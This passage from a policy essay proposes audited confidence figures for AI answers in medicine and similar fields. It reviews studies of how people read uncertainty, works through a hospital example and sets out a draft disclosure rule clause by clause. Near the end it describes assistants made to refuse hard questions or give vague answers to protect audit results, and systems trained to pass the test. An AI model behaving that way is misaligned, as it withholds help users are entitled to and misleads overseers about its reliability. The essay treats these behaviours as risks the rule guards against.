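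Using records from 11 health plans, Lu and colleagues (2014) estimated that after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents fell 31% below its previous trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose 22% above theirs. They found no change in deaths by suicide. Barber and colleagues replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, since they include accidents and miss most attempts by other means, and that other national data showed no increase. In 2024 Soumerai and colleagues, some of whom had co-written the 2014 study, reviewed 34 studies and concluded from the 11 strongest that the warnings had reduced care and led to more overdoses and suicides.

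There is good evidence that treatment fell. It is plausible that the fall caused deaths, but this is harder to establish because many other things affect suicide rates. Either way, doctors and families found it easier to avoid the drug than to arrange the extra visits. Similarly, a doctor who sees a low confidence figure may find it easier to discard a correct answer than to check the record.

### What people infer from an AI system's answer

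Without a confidence figure, people judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants language models' answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and their judgments were a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' own token probabilities. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, for example by opening doubtful answers with "I'm not sure", participants overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

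The exact wording of an uncertainty statement matters. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system wrote "I'm not sure, but...", they agreed with it less often and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

People can respond sensibly to a confidence figure and still make no better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, and showed them an AI system's prediction. Participants who also saw the system's confidence relied on it more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate. They had no better information than the system in the cases that were hard for it. A doctor with access to the patient's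 record has better information than the system, so a confidence figure should be more useful to the doctor than it was to the participants.

Li and colleagues (2024) found that people struggled to notice when an AI system's displayed confidence was too high or too low, and made worse decisions as a result. Telling them about the miscalibration helped them notice it, but they then relied on the system too little, so their decisions did not improve. Confidence figures therefore have to be corrected before users see them.

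### Choosing between good and bad systems

Accuracy figures for a whole AI system seem to help people choose one, even if they don't make people use it wisely. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 330 people were given 30 problems about skin cancer images, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. For each problem, they could decide alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, but a third of the bad ones had a high accuracy score, as could happen if a developer tested a system on unrepresentative data.

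When three of the ten systems were bad, eight had high scores and one of those eight was bad, so picking any of the eight gave about an 81% chance of a right answer. When nine were bad, four had high scores and three of those scores were misleading, so the chance fell to 34%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so it made sense to delegate in the first market but never in the second.

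Participants adjusted far less than that. Showing the scores had no detectable effect on how often they delegated, but it steered them away from bad systems. With the scores, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another group also saw the quality of each system's data, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They still handed over only 58% of the problems, so they earned almost a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. The participants weren't choosing equipment for a hospital, but a hospital's buyer also has to compare systems. A buyer also has time to ask how the provider obtained a score, which would expose misleading scores.

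More detailed labels can reduce readers' trust. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no label, a one-line label or a detailed label about the use of AI. Only the detailed label reduced trust and subscriptions, while both labels led readers to check sources more often. About two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a short label with more available on request. The labels described how journalists had used AI and gave no accuracy figures, so the study is relevant only to layout. It gives some support for showing a short figure on the screen with the test record one click away.

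### When a doctor should check

The right response to a confidence figure depends on two costs. Suppose checking an answer from the hospital assistant takes 2 minutes, and an error that nobody catches costs 60 minutes on average to put right. If the chance of error is *p*, leaving the answer unchecked costs 60*p* minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile when

60p > 2, so p > 1/30

The doctor should therefore check any answer with a confidence below about 96.7%. An answer marked 98% has an expected cost of 1.2 minutes, less than the check. For one marked 68%, it is 19.2 minutes. Over the month's 10,000 answers, the choices compare like this, assuming that a check always finds the error:

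| Policy | Time spent checking | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 hours | 800 hours | 800 hours |
| Check everything | 333 hours | 0 hours | 333 hours |
| Check only answers marked 68% | 67 hours | 160 hours | 227 hours |

If the provider labelled every answer 92%, doctors following the rule would check all of them. The more informative figures therefore save the hospital 107 hours a month.

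The saving depends on the stated confidence being accurate near the threshold. If the 8,000 answers marked 98% were right only 95% of the time, leaving them unchecked would lose 400 hours, while checking them would take 267. An error of 3 points might be harmless at 60%, where the doctor would check anyway, but here it changes which decision is right. The calibration test should be strictest around the confidence level at which users change what they do.

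Checks also miss some errors. If a doctor's check catches only 80% of them, it prevents 48 minutes of harm per error on average instead of 60, and the threshold rises to 1 in 24.

### What to put on the screen

The evidence favours a number with an instruction over a word alone. For the doubtful answers, the screen could show "68%: about 1 in 3 answers like this is wrong. Check the record." The frequency makes clear what the percentage refers to, and the instruction means the doctor doesn't have to work out the threshold for action, which LeClerc's students failed to do. Colour can draw attention to the instruction, but it should change at that threshold. It should never replace the number, because "green" is as vague as "common" and about one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green.

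It is less clear whether every answer should show a figure. If every answer has one, readers may ignore them, like the dozens of side effects on a typical drug label. But if only doubtful answers have one, doctors may assume the others are certain, and a pharmacist with a lower threshold than the doctor's would have no figure to use. A reasonable compromise is to show a small figure on every answer and add a prominent instruction only to those below the threshold. At the hospital, a fifth of answers would carry an instruction. If the share were much higher, the hospital might do better to restrict the assistant to easier questions.

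Few doctors will read the calibration record during a shift, so it should go to the hospital's buyers. Low readership was one of ONC's reasons for repealing its model cards. The buyers should also set the threshold for checking, since they know what checks and errors cost. The hospital should log how often doctors open the record after an instruction to check. If they open it half the time, as with the laboratory tests in Wagner's study, the remaining errors are as much the hospital's problem as the provider's.

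A hospital could test the display before relying on it. It could randomly assign half its doctors to see the figures and instructions, and have adjudicators review the doubtful answers in both groups. In a month, each group would receive about 320 wrong answers marked 68%. If doctors without the figures caught about half of their errors, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 11 percentage points. The hospital would need longer if a few doctors asked most of the questions.

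## A draft disclosure rule, clause by clause

Several American laws and proposals from 2026 contain parts of a workable rule, although none requires an AI system to show how confident it is. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers precautions against catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and doesn't test everyday answers. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

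Connecticut has chosen a voluntary pilot. The state will approve up to five organisations to verify AI models, and each organisation will propose the measurable targets it uses, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The Assembly later moved the pilot into another bill on similar terms. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller plan for the auditors, in which a central fund would choose and pay them.

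The draft rule below adds the missing tested confidence figure. The last column shows which parts rest on evidence or precedent and which are only proposals.

| Clause | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The rule covers AI systems in medicine, lending, hiring and public services, for questions that two independent reviewers can usually settle for under $50 an answer | Proposal |
| Event | Each figure is the probability that a particular claim is right when the system makes it, judged against a source named in advance | Precedent: rain forecasts |
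| Form | The provider shows a percentage beside each answer, with an instruction to check if it is below the deployer's threshold. If the figures predict no better than the base rate, the provider shows only the base rate | Evidence for the number; the rest is a proposal |
| Test | The auditor checks 250 answers in each confidence band. A band fails if the average figure and the share right differ by more than 3 points, and by more than luck would explain 19 times in 20 | Statistics; the 3 points are a proposal |
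| Sampling | The regulator draws answers at random from 12 weeks of live use, at most one per patient or customer, and adds hidden cases for rare, dangerous questions | Evidence; the 12 weeks are a proposal |
| Publication | Within 30 days, the provider publishes the results, the number of checks and the refusal rate for each kind of question and each large group of users | Precedent: rating agencies, Illinois |
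| Updates | After a material change, the screen says "not yet retested" until the system passes again | Precedent: Connecticut; the label is a proposal |
| Auditor | The regulator assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee from a fund that providers finance. Other reviewers repeat a fifth of the checks | Evidence: a field experiment |
| Penalties | After a first failure, the provider must correct the figures. After a second, it must withdraw them and pay a fine that grows with the gap, in either direction | Proposal, based on the Brier score |
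| Limits on use | Until the figures have passed three yearly audits, they are no defence in court, and no regulator may require a minimum figure for a licence or an exemption from human review | Evidence on incentives; the three years are a proposal |

### A legal duty on the provider

A voluntary scheme would be easier to pass. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that Connecticut's pilot gives companies a "meaningful market incentive" to take part, because those that are verified can use this as evidence in private lawsuits. But the providers with the worst figures have the most reason to stay out, and a buyer can't tell whether an unverified system is bad or merely untested.

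Insurers could also demand audits before covering a hospital's AI systems. They care about accuracy because they pay for some of the harm. But most wrong answers never lead to a claim, so insurers would learn little about calibration from claims. They could supplement the rule by relying on the published audits.

The draft makes the provider responsible for the figures and the deployer responsible for keeping the answers and supplying the sample. Lawmakers could instead put the whole duty on deployers, who have the questions and the records, but a hospital usually can't correct the model itself, and every hospital would have to repeat the same work. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside software firm for its data and failed to give state auditors complete records on time.

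### What the system shows

The rule's scope depends on how a model is used, since the same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another. The $50 limit excludes questions that are too expensive to check. Assuming a reviewer costs $150 an hour, two reviewers who each need five minutes would cost $25 an answer. A clinician needed 92 minutes to mark the errors in one long AI-written summary, and two reviewers taking that long would cost $460. The whole summary would fall outside the rule, but individual claims in it could still qualify. If a law covered every answer from every AI system, many of the confidence figures would be impossible to test.

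If the event is fixed in advance, a provider can't redefine "right" after seeing the results. For the hospital assistant, the event is that the patient's record supports the claim.

The draft asks for a number because, in experiments, people overestimated the likelihood of side effects described as "common" and made better decisions when given the percentage chance of ice. An overall error rate would be easier to produce, and such rates helped people avoid bad systems in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. However, the draft uses an overall rate only when a system's figures for individual answers add no information.

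*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) proposes naming the type of source instead of giving a confidence score, on the grounds that expressed confidence tracks accuracy poorly. A user looking for a doctor would learn that the system had checked a name against an official Medicare directory, or that the name came only from its training data. The objection to confidence scores is strong for raw figures but weaker for figures that have passed an audit. The screen could show both, so that the user can see where to check a name from the source label and judge how urgently to check it from the percentage.

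### How the auditor tests it

The test has two conditions so that a band doesn't fail because of chance or a gap too small to matter. The regulator also has to set in advance the bands, the wording used to ask for confidence, and how disputed answers are treated. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) cites research showing that comparisons between confidence scores can change with the measurement protocol, even when the answers and which ones are judged correct stay the same.

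Live sampling makes it harder to train a system for the test, and taking one answer per patient reduces the effect of errors that occur together. The deployer needs a log that shows whether anyone has altered it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident.

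The auditor probably doesn't need the provider's trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of small prediction models. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal calculations. A calibration test also compares averages, so the result may carry over, although they did not study calibration. That access mattered much more for detecting whether a developer had substituted the response to a different question. Taking answers from the hospital's log, rather than from the provider, makes that substitution difficult.

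Publication has to serve a particular reader, and the audit results are for buyers, who can use them to compare systems. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that disclosure laws can require the wrong information, fail to verify it, or produce information that changes nobody's behaviour. The provider should also publish how many versions it tested, since Chou and colleagues showed how much a developer can gain by choosing among similar models.

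Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies average about two months between model releases, so a provider that adopted every release would never finish a 12-week test. After each update, the regulator could first have the new version answer 250 questions from the last audit. Reviewers would only have to judge the answers that had changed, perhaps 50, and the system could show provisional figures while the auditor collected a live sample. The provider might have trained on the old questions, so this quick test can't replace the live one.

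A material change should include new search settings, new instructions and a new group of users, as well as changes to the model. In the study of local recommendations, the same model gave a real referral or an invented one depending on a search setting. Retesting on a fixed yearly schedule would be simpler, but the published results could then describe a system that no longer exists.

### Who audits, and what failure brings

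Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, provided that the pay doesn't depend on the results and neither side has a financial interest in the other. Even with those safeguards, the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, the same auditors reported more truthfully at plants where the regulator had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them, according to Duflo and colleagues. The draft copies the experiment's random assignment, central payment and 20% rate of repeat checks.

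Kalkar and colleagues would let a company object to an auditor only because of a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the industry. This milder approach would be easier to set up while qualified auditors are scarce, but companies would still choose their own auditors.

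The fine applies to underconfidence as well as overconfidence because a provider fined only for overconfidence could avoid the fine by always stating 0%. Illinois excuses false statements about catastrophic risk if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The draft has no such exception because the auditor would then have to investigate what the provider believed. Instead, the draft protects honest providers by letting them correct their figures before any fine.

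The rule limits how the figures can be used because German banks estimated lower default probabilities when the estimates affected their capital requirements. Connecticut is less strict and lets verified companies use their verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. This may attract companies to a voluntary scheme, but a mandatory rule doesn't need that reward, and courts shouldn't decide an injured patient's case on an untested figure.

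### The hospital's first audit

Suppose the assistant puts 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly answers in the top confidence band, from 90% to 99%, and their average stated confidence is 95%. The auditor samples 250 of them. If the stated confidence is calibrated, about 237.5 should be right, with a standard error of √(250 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 3.4 answers. The band passes if 230 to 245 are right.

The auditor finds 225 right answers, 12.5 fewer than expected, a shortfall of 3.6 standard errors. A calibrated assistant would do this badly about once in 1,200 audits. If the true share right is 90%, doctors are receiving about 600 wrong answers a month in this band, instead of the 300 the figures imply.

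The test is less certain when the gap is smaller:

| True share right, when the average figure is 95% | Chance that the band fails |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 92% | 44% |
| 90% | 83% |

Because each audit tests three bands, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would fail at least one in roughly one audit in nine. This is another reason not to fine a provider for a first failure.

After the failure, the provider has ten working days to correct the figures and tell every hospital that uses this version. It can use the auditor's 250 answers to recalibrate. If it disputes the result, it may keep its own figure on the screen, but only beside the audited record: "225 of 250 checked answers like this were right." Giving the provider this choice also makes the rule easier to defend against a free-speech challenge in the United States.

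The auditor then draws 250 new answers. Suppose the provider has lowered the average figure only to 94%, and 224 are right. The expected number is 235, so the band fails again. The provider must now replace the figures in this band with "no tested confidence figure", and the hospital may end its contract without a charge. The provider also pays a fine:

fine = $1,000 × number of answers × gap²

The gap is 4.4 percentage points. If the assistant gave 18,000 such answers in the three months since the first failure, the fine is about $35,000. A provider that had overcorrected, stating 82% confidence when 90% of the answers were right, would owe about $115,000. To stop a provider from exaggerating again after each successful correction, another failure within two years should also count as a second failure.

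If a single clinician reviewed the answers and misjudged 3% of them, a perfectly calibrated band would fail more than a third of the time. Two clinicians should therefore judge each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements. For 250 answers at five minutes each, this takes about 43 hours, and repeating a fifth of the checks takes another 4. At $150 an hour, reviewing one band costs about $7,000 and reviewing all three costs about $21,000, excluding administration and secure access to records. That is about 18 cents for each of the 120,000 answers the assistant gives a year.

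### Questions without an agreed answer

The rule leaves out questions with no agreed answer, so it may cover only the easier part of an assistant's work. Users might also assume that an answer without a confidence figure is safe. The best remedy is to label such answers as matters of judgment and publish how many there are. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want auditors to disclose when no reliable method exists, and to be free to report that the evidence is insufficient. The rule would achieve little in a field where most answers carried that label, but that would still be better than inventing percentages.

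### Long tasks for AI agents

An AI agent may work for hours on one task, and nobody may know for weeks whether it succeeded. If a hospital gives an agent 40 such tasks a month, collecting 250 results takes more than six months, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. The rule therefore can't require a tested probability for such tasks, but it can require a record of past successes and apply the ordinary test to smaller steps that reviewers can check, such as whether a prescription matches the doctor's order.

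An agent's confidence can also determine when it must stop. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) argues that an AI system that prescribes drugs on its own should hand the decision to a clinician when its confidence is low. Its confidence would need to be well calibrated near the level that triggers the handover, or it would stop too rarely or too often.

### Models that other people alter

A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't control what others do to it. Retraining may change its confidence figures, and anyone can hide them with a few lines of code. The duty should therefore fall on whoever supplies the finished system to the deployer. If a hospital downloads a model and builds its own assistant, the hospital is the provider. It will at least have access to the model's token probabilities and activations.

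Illinois law already treats altering a model as part of developing it, since the computing power a developer uses to fine-tune an existing model counts towards the law's threshold. The draft rule doesn't cover people who alter a model for private use at home, because no disclosure rule will reach them.

### Privacy of live records

Reviewers must read patients' records to judge the answers, and patients may not want strangers to see those records. Removing names helps but doesn't make a detailed record anonymous. It is safest for reviewers to work inside the hospital's system, under its confidentiality rules, and send out only the counts. Illinois lets developers impose similar conditions to protect their secrets, including review on their premises and limits on copying.

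Independent review of real records is feasible. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tool that warned clinicians about possible errors at 15 clinics in Nairobi. After Kenyan health authorities and an ethics committee approved the study, independent physicians rated visits using records without patients' identities. The hospital's yearly audit would need 750 answers, so reviewers would see at most 750 patients' records.

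### Cost to small firms

A bill of $21,000 would mean little to a large provider but might deter a start-up. For a provider supplying 1,000 answers a month, it comes to $1.75 an answer. Illinois applies its audit duty only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but a threshold that high would probably exempt most makers of specialised medical tools. A better rule would make contributions to the fund rise with the number of answers a provider supplies. A very small provider could show "no tested confidence figure" until it had enough answers to sample.

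A provider with 20 hospitals could draw one sample across all of them, taking 12 or 13 answers from each hospital in every band. This would test the average across hospitals but might miss one where the assistant did badly.

The rule also saves money by letting firms choose how they estimate confidence. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova report that some methods run a model 10 to 50 times for each answer, while a few need only about 10% more computation. A small firm can choose a cheap method if the resulting figures pass.

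AI reviewers could cut the largest cost, but they don't always agree with physicians. Korom and colleagues found that the Nairobi tool reduced treatment errors by 13% when physicians judged the cases and by 22% when GPT-4.1 did. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which has the same developer as GPT-4.1. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives its lowest grade to audits in which the testers use models from the same family as the audited system and the operator can rewrite the logs. A regulator could let AI reviewers from another family handle the simple answers, once their ratings had matched clinicians' ratings on a separate sample.

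### Systems that become less helpful

A provider might protect its results by making the assistant refuse hard questions or give vague answers. The rule gives it less reason to do so than an accuracy requirement would, since answers marked 68% don't hurt the calibration result if about 68% of them are right. Refusals would also appear in the published results. Reviewers should count an answer with no definite claim as a refusal, or the provider could conceal refusals by wording them as vague answers.

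Some providers will still decide that giving no answer looks better than giving one with an honest confidence of 55%. A regulator could respond by publishing the share of questions that each system answers within a fixed error limit, but it should hesitate to fine providers for refusals, since fines would encourage guessing.
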